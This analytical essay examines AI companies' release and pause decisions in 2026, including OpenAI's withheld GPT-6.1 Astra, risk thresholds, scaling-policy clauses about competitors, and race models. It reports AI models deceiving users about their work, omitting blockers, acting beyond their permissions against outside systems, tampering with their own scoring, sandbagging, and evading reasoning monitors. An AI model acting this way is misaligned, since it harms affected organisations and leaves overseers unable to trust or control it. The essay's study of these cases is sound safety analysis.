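On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back a model that it had meant to release in October. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), which reported that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was also more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

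Each fault makes the other more dangerous. If a model deletes the wrong files and admits it, the user can restore them from a backup. If it says the job went well, the user may not find out until the backup is gone. The new model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had set a higher standard. OpenAI had found it better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task.

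The *Journal* wrote that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release. In the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) wrote that the company was "delaying" it, and quoted Jain as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain promised no later date in the quoted words, and Zeff reported that the company would turn to improving the safety of future models. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that this did not rule out a later launch.

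OpenAI's later releases fit "scrapped" better. In October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documented a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The next Astra model was GPT-6.2, released on November 17, and OpenAI compared its safety with that of GPT-6 Astra. So OpenAI dropped the unreleased model but only delayed the improvement its customers were waiting for, by two to seven weeks, depending on when in October the model would have launched.

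OpenAI gave up fairly little with that hold, because it had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before the announcement, and so still had new products to sell. Regret at causing harm was also unusually easy to imagine. The company had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization, and it had paused training of its most advanced models the previous week. The football experiments suggest that a release on schedule would have been very hard to forgive if it had then done similar damage.

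The decision also fits the rule that OpenAI wrote after the flattering update in 2025. Under that rule, deception would block a launch even when other results were good, as GPT-6.1 Astra's were. The link between the rule and the decision is an inference. The decision was also easier than the one in 2025, when managers had only the testers' impressions, because GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on tests designed to measure whether it does what people want.

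Outside experts mostly approved of the hold. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. He also noted that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without that probability, an outsider can't work out whether the hold had the higher expected value, just as a decision about the car would depend on how often its brakes fail.

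Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide. A company that holds back one model because it dreads regret may release the next when the dread has faded, and the people at risk have no say in either decision.

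#### The replacement

The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra gives some idea of what the hold achieved. OpenAI gave access to the model on October 26 to SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological dangers. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its outer layer of biological filters switched off rarely refused to help testers evade the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every such request. Every variant had refused these requests when all the safeguards were on, so the flaw would have mattered only if the outer filters had failed. Still, OpenAI repaired it before launch, during about three weeks of outside testing.

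The results on honesty are less reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the safety results OpenAI published with GPT-6.2. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behaviour, which it calls "blocker deception". The behaviour resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. Presumably the fault was milder this time, or OpenAI judged that the model's other qualities made up for it.

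OpenAI's results may also make the model look better behaved than it is. It showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground if its models only match earlier scores while tests become more misleading and the models more capable. In the seven weeks after September 28, OpenAI produced a model that, judging by its tests, behaved better than the one it had dropped, but it did not establish whether the new model was safe.

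### Models that never leave the company

Holding back a model's release does not protect people from accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the models that played a key part in that attack was unreleased and had no public name. OpenAI later deactivated that model.

Anthropic found similar cases when it reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In three incidents, Claude models had reached the live systems of three outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The models involved included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet, so the models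 attacked real companies while doing what their testers had asked. The rate was low, at about one incident per 47,000 runs, but it is more concerning for a company that runs so many tests.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called only "Model 2". It appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. But Anthropic's staff were using it "heavily" for coding, AI agent work and generating data. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without meaning to release them. Anthropic did not present the decision as a sacrifice for safety, and regret of either kind may have played no part in it.

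Keeping Model 2 inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but doesn't prevent the model from making mistakes or committing sabotage in Anthropic's own systems. If the model wrote a hidden flaw into code that Anthropic later shipped, the flaw could also reach people who had never had access to the model. In that case, the damage would be the same whether Anthropic released Model 2 or held it back, so the company would have no reason to regret choosing one over the other. Any regret would be about having used the model internally, a separate decision that usually gets much less public attention.

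Anthropic itself had become less sure of the internal risk. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It wrote of Model 2 that it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what its models could do.

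## Risk thresholds and safety cases fixed in advance

Anthropic kept using its models after raising its estimate of the misalignment risk to "low", so it evidently considered "low" acceptable. How much risk a company will accept depends partly on what it expects to lose by waiting, which can change the week a rival announces a launch. A company can try to set its limit in advance, as a seller at an auction sets a reserve price, the lowest she will take, before the bidding starts. The equivalent for a release is a reserve threshold, the highest estimated risk at which the company would still go ahead.

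### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that releasing a model now leaves the company better off by B than waiting if the model is safe, and worse off by H if it isn't. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, releasing has the higher expected value when

(1 − p) · B > p · H

Solving for p gives the reserve threshold:

p < B / (B + H)

With B = 10 and H = 100, an executive who goes by expected value releases the model if the risk is below 10/110, or 9.1%. A regret-averse executive first puts both gaps through Q, the function that gives large gaps more than proportional weight. With Q(x) = x^1.5, B counts as 31.6 and H as 1,000, so her threshold is 31.6/1,031.6, or 3.1%. (The thresholds in Case 1 were lower, at 5.8% and 1.8%, because releasing early gained only 2 when no rival shipped.)

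A company loses more by waiting when a rival is about to release a model. Waiting may also prevent less harm if the rival's model would do some of the same damage.

| Situation | B | H | Threshold by expected value | Threshold with regret aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival close | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| Rival about to take customers | 40 | 100 | 28.6% | 20.2% |
| Rival's model would do half the damage anyway | 10 | 50 | 16.7% | 8.2% |
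| Both | 40 | 50 | 44.4% | 41.7% |

Both executives reject a model with a 15% risk as too dangerous in the top row and accept it in the row below. The risk is the same in both rows, and they accept it in the second because the alternative is worse for them. If the public gains little when one company makes a sale instead of another, B hardly rises for the public, and the company is accepting a risk that it can justify only by its own financial gain.

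The regret-averse executive is stricter in every row, but the rival affects her threshold more. When B rises from 10 to 40, the other executive's threshold roughly triples, while hers becomes more than six times as high because this Q weights a gap of 40 eight times as heavily as a gap of 10. An executive who uses minimax regret has no reserve threshold, because that rule ignores probabilities.

An executive can't know whether a rival will ship, so her threshold depends on how likely she thinks it is. The structural biologists who overestimated their rivals put the chance of being scooped at 27%, when it was about 8% in the most comparable races. Suppose she makes the same mistake, and B is 40 if the rival ships and 10 if it doesn't. Her regret-averse threshold rises from 4.7% to 8.4%, and she releases a model with a 6% risk that she would have held back if she had known the true odds.

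### What a safety case has to show

To use a reserve threshold, a company needs an estimate of p, and a safety case is an argument that p is low enough. Suppose staff believe that, without safeguards, there is a 40% chance that someone will use a model to do serious damage. They argue that the model's refusals stop 80% of such attempts and that monitoring stops 70% of the rest. The remaining risk is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 2.4%, which is below both thresholds for a company with no close rival.

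A reviewer might object that a trick that fools the model will often fool the monitor too. If monitoring stops only 40% of the attempts that get past the refusals, the risk is 4.8%. The executive who goes by expected value still releases the model, but the regret-averse one now holds it back. The regret-averse executive's decision changed because of one assumption about whether the two safeguards fail together, and testing each safeguard separately would not have shown whether they do.

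Staff rarely have a single figure for the risk, and when they have a range, the decision can depend on whether they must prove the model safe or prove it dangerous. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any risk between 1% and 15%, and the threshold is 9.1%. Staff can't prove the model safe, because the risk could be 15%, or dangerous, because it could be 1%, so the company holds the model if the rule requires proof of safety and releases it if the rule requires proof of danger. But if a rival pushes the threshold up to 28.6%, the whole range falls below it and the company releases the model under either rule. A strict burden of proof therefore gives little protection if the threshold can rise.

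OpenAI mostly places the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. It treats the results of capability tests as a lower bound, since users may later get more out of a model, and it has counted models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. OpenAI applies the same default on a much smaller scale when it monitors training. If staff receive a top-priority alert about a model's behaviour and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity.

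Anthropic moved in the same direction in October 2024, when it replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement for "an affirmative case" that each model was far enough from the capability thresholds. Making that case became harder as the models improved. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. If tests keep getting less informative, a company that must prove safety will eventually have to hold back every new model or accept weaker proof.

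### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both define some of their capability thresholds relative to a fixed date, so that competitors' releases don't shift them. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, every dangerous model that a rival released would make the next one look less dangerous.

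Competitors matter later, when the companies decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs and whether to delay it. The table summarizes the relevant clauses in OpenAI's 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Company | Situation | Evidence required | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | May lower its own safeguards, under conditions |
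| Anthropic | No rival will soon have a "highly capable" model | Clear evidence | Delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Anthropic | All rivals with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it is safe | Strong evidence | Delays as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Anthropic | A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Strong evidence | Makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
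| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Not specified | May not adopt its own |

OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards only if it can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred". It must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

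The clause concerns only H, the harm that OpenAI's caution can still prevent once a careless rival has made the same help available. It does not permit OpenAI to respond to a rise in B, so losing customers to a careful rival would not justify lowering safeguards, nor would suspecting that a careless one is about to launch. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival could influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause. The requirement to announce an adjustment does not clearly extend to that ordinary judgment.

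Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead applies only if the company has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", and lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Bringing the commitment into force therefore takes strong evidence, but ending it takes only a change of belief. An executive who overestimates how close a rival is would end the delay too early in good faith.

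The clause also covers few models. A "highly capable" model is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it only if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for at most five times their cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. A model that is dangerous only because it can break into computers, as Mythos was, would not qualify on that ground.

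The table does not require Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is probably when executives most fear being beaten. In that case, its decision-makers choose whether to delay, but the company has promised to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever others do. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the policy does not cover.

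### From a promise to pause to a significant lead

Anthropic's original policy depended much less on competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the first version, from September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The company could revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Many readers nevertheless took the policy as a promise to stop if necessary, even if other developers did not.

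Version 3.0 replaced that commitment when it took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The call for strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained is mostly in the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The clause about a significant lead is one of the few places where those recommendations bind the company.

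Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In the formula, B therefore includes a public benefit as well as a private one. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

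A contract dispute around the time of the revision gave the argument some support. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but the department had still found another supplier. The dispute is also some evidence that Anthropic was still willing to give up business for its principles.

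GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains Anthropic's other reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A fixed threshold doesn't remove the pressure to release. Staff who cannot raise the limit from 9.1% can still lower their estimate from 15% to 8%, which an outsider would find harder to detect than a change in the published policy.

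Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, rejected competition as an excuse for the change. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios. He argued that the companies had spent years obstructing regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had instead pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. He said all the companies gave in to the incentives, and called Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked most about safety.

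Tegmark's reply is about how the companies got into this position, and it doesn't show that Anthropic would make the world safer by pausing alone now if its rivals would continue. A more direct objection is that the lead clause is weakest in a close race. If two companies with the same clause are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to delay, even if both would prefer to. The argument that pausing alone is dangerous also depends on the company's judgment that it is more careful than its rivals, which every company has a motive to believe.

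Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This answers the complaint that the new policy prevents caution, but a company can pause without any policy. The 2023 version was valuable because it limited Anthropic's discretion over whether to pause.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's rules faced a similar test in August 2026. Under its 2025 framework, a model has Critical hacking ability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for that level.

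OpenAI had therefore fixed the threshold in advance but not how it would respond if a model reached it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 document, had pointed out that the responses to Critical thresholds were not specified. OpenAI had written that it would update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

Astra was the first model for which OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before. Without waiting for proof, it introduced stricter security, monitored the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent, and paused internal Astra activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber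 capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking skills.

It is debatable whether this amounted to the halt described in the framework. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls, while many other tasks with the model were still on hold on August 18. If the controls OpenAI introduced that month counted as the missing Critical standard, the company could continue any work that met them. But in that case, it was writing the standard for a model it already had and wanted to release.

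On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The evidence is a fair example of a safety case, with one argument about criminals and another about the model acting on its own.

On misuse by criminals, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone could not have been enough for the safety case. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relied on separate filters, closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, and limits on who could use the most advanced hacking functions.

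OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face break-in to assess the danger of the model acting on its own. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also believed, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the original break-in.

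One part of the safety case had weakened. OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra misbehaved less often than its predecessor, but the monitors were less likely to catch misbehaviour it tried to hide. OpenAI judged that the improvement in behaviour mattered more, and released Astra 27 days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level.

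Neither of the September announcements included a probability of severe harm. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so outsiders cannot compare the risk it accepts with 9.1%, 3.1% or any other figure. They also cannot tell whether the company would have accepted the same level of risk in July as in September.

There were also questions about who was assessing the risks at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

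The same article quoted two outsiders who approved of the slowdown. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on "market pressures". A fixed reserve threshold should keep those pressures out of the decision. Toner's approach would do the same only if the company didn't lower its safety standards to save time.

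### Can a company bind itself?

A company that fixes its reserve threshold early because it expects to overestimate its rivals later is acting much like Ulysses in Homer's *Odyssey*. He has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, because he knows that he will want to change course and that he will be wrong.

The benefit of fixing a threshold in advance depends on how often later alarms about rivals would be false. In the example of the model with a 15% risk, the 9.1% threshold was set when no rival was close. Later the executives believe that a rival is about to ship and that B has risen to 40. If they are right, the company gives up 0.85 × 40 − 0.15 × 100 = 19 in expected value by keeping to the old threshold. If they are wrong and B is still 10, it avoids an expected loss of 0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 10 = 6.5. A company that counted only its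 own gains and losses would want to be bound only if at least about three in four such alarms were false. The case for binding is much stronger for anyone who gives full weight to harm outside the company and little to which company makes the sale.

The obvious objection to treating thresholds fixed in advance as binding is that the company can change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but can rely on it that same day.

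The company has used this power many times, not only in February 2026. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days later than its policy required, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before its models reached the level below. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

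Each change had a reason. Anthropic argued, for example, that the small number of employees who might be able to steal a model hardly affected the risk from biological weapons, because the main danger was many users getting past its safeguards. That may well be correct. But a company under pressure can nearly always find a respectable reason for a change it wants, and the timing made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the reason or the deadline had prompted the change.

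One objection to fixing thresholds in advance is that they should change when the evidence does. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when nobody had seen a model like Astra. The company began rewriting the framework in August 2026 and tightened its security beyond what the old text required. Refusing to revise a rule can also be dangerous, because an early rule may have missed the worst risks.

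When a company revises a threshold, it should treat evidence about the model differently from evidence about the competition. In 2024 Anthropic decided that an early threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own was too low to require its next level of safeguards, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. That was a judgment about how dangerous the ability was, and whether it was right didn't depend on what other AI companies were doing. A company can usefully check any revision by asking whether it would still want the change if it had no rivals.

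Anthropic's worry that its old policy discouraged honest reporting passes this check, because a company without rivals would also dislike expensive safeguards. The clause about a significant lead fails the check, and Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise. A revision that fails may still be right, because caution can prevent less harm when a rival is careless, but the company should have to produce evidence about the rival. OpenAI's clause requires such evidence, while Anthropic's requires it only before the commitment to delay begins.

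Anticipated regret may give a risk threshold some force even when the company can rewrite it. If an executive released a model in breach of her own published threshold and it did harm, she would have little defence. She would regain most of that defence by changing the threshold before the release, so the threshold's force depends on how embarrassing it would be to change. Anthropic tries to make some changes embarrassing by publishing its progress against the goals in its safety roadmap and saying that it will avoid weakening them "simply because we are unable to achieve them".

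When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk from a model, it must write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. A company that names those conditions before a rival appears has less room to invent new ones afterwards. Outsiders could check the record. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These organisations can report on whether a safety case is sound, but OpenAI still decides how much risk to accept.

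Another approach is to have every company accept the same threshold, so that B does not rise at all. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which OpenAI's leaders called for this. They argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and proposed that all developers show that their safeguards are adequate before taking models past agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, which had declined in Astra. The proposal does not yet specify where the threshold would be or how a company would pass.

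## Pausing training when rivals may continue

A company that holds back a finished model can still use it internally and release it if a rival gets too close. Pausing training leaves the company with no new model to release and will probably delay its later models too. The company gives up future competitive position, which is harder to value than a lost contract.

A company that pauses training may finish less than a week later for each week it pauses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating engineering work to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, a company at full speed gets through this period in 18 months, and its research capacity doubles every year because it keeps adding chips. A six-week pause at the start delays the finish by only about two weeks, because by the end the company has nearly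 three times its initial capacity and can make up the missed work faster. A six-week pause just before the finish delays it by almost the full six weeks. Executives who believed this would expect to regret a late pause much more than an early one.

The harm a pause prevents is also harder to see. Engineers can find a flaw in a model they are holding back, but after a pause the dangerous model may never exist. Anthropic has some unusual evidence of what such a model might have been like. In April 2026 it spent about a month repairing its reinforcement learning environments and found faults in over 10% of them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that let models cheat. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and interfered with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models did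 not misbehave to the same degree, and the company suspects that the repairs prevented worse incidents than the ones it had.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed training twice in the second half of 2026.

| Company and date | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until August 28 | Agents had acted beyond their permissions, and Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability |
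| Anthropic, announced August 31 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, for several weeks | Agents had acted beyond their permissions during security tests |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its most advanced models | Agents had again exceeded their instructions |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Pretraining of its next model, delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January | The company wanted better security and alignment first |

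All of these pauses were partial. During its first pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs to study how its models behaved. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The monitoring continues to use computing power after a pause ends.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on September 2 that Anthropic had paused "training of unreleased models". Anthropic described a narrower pause that covered only the riskier practice environments. By then most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments still needed manual review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

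Both companies also kept releasing models. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 came out in early September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, during Anthropic's second delay. A company with several models at different stages can pause training for weeks before its customers notice a gap in releases.

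*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's second delay as a delay in starting pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, though some press reports called it a delayed release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists postponed launches as a separate measure. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

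Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap. He put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the delay used up roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size.

Outsiders could not check how much Anthropic had really given up by delaying. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage on the forum LessWrong. One reader there asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers for later stages of training in the meantime. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Both points are reasonable. If a company starts a training run in January instead of November, outsiders can't tell whether it was waiting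 for better security or for computers to become available.

### Who wants to slow down

Over the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. But people who say the race is too dangerous disagree about what one company should do while the others continue.

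Amodei wants everyone to slow down but rejects stopping. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In his first essay on pacing, in September, he proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In his second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might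 then build the most powerful systems first. He also proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

Altman agreed with the September essay and committed OpenAI to the same first step, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that month that racing forward "at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who took the stakes seriously. According to Axios, he believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

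Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September because he did not want to contribute to the race. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, supported him publicly and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, thought the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

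US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Someone who believes that expects to regret being beaten so much that they will accept a great deal of risk to avoid it.

Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Anthropic had already called in June for a slowdown that leading companies could verify. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

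*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises a different objection, that a company in the lead pulls its competitors towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei argues that Anthropic can encourage those practices by setting an example, and that this works best from the lead. In a footnote, he concedes that a company in second place can still set an example, only less effectively. That weakens the case against a six-week pause, because the company would keep much of its influence even if it lost the lead.

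### When everyone shares the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competitors would not stop voluntarily, however great the danger, if the catastrophe hit everyone equally.

Tan imagines two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the mental work people do. Deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π and then creates value V. The player who deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower, who gets a share S of that value. If the AGI isn't safe, the catastrophe costs each player D. The players can expect

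Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same for both. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it, so leading is better than following whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I

Suppose that V is 100, D is 1,000, I is 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and the follower gets nothing from a safe AGI. The leader can expect 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and the follower −200, so each player would rather lead than follow, although both expect a loss. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, they could expect −330 and −400, and leading would still be better by 70.

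With these figures, a player prefers leading to following once V exceeds 12.5, but for the leader, deploying is worth the risk only if V exceeds 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it, because a larger D raises the upper limit but does not affect the lower one.

In this example, both players would be better off if neither deployed, since each would get 0. Tan leaves out that option by treating the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins whether to develop AGI safely. In that model, the players can sustain cooperation if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

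The cancellation has a close parallel in regret theory. If the same catastrophe would happen whoever deployed, an executive who led would lose 1,000, but she would be worse off than if she had not led by only the 10 she spent. As in the hospital example, a loss that occurs whatever she chooses adds nothing to the regret sum, however large it is.

The result is similar if the two companies' models would fail for unrelated reasons. In Tan's example, there would be a 16% chance that only hers failed and a 16% chance that only the rival's did. Leading is worse by 1,010 in the first case and better by 1,090 in the second. She can imagine intensely regretting either choice, but the two regrets almost cancel out.

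#### If the winner does not take all

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. With the figures above, a player stops wanting to lead once the follower's share reaches about 44%. By coincidence, the second team received roughly this share of citations in the races to solve protein structures. The biologists surveyed expected the second team to get only about 29%, and a player who believed this would still deploy. The race in Tan's model could therefore continue because players underestimate the follower's share.

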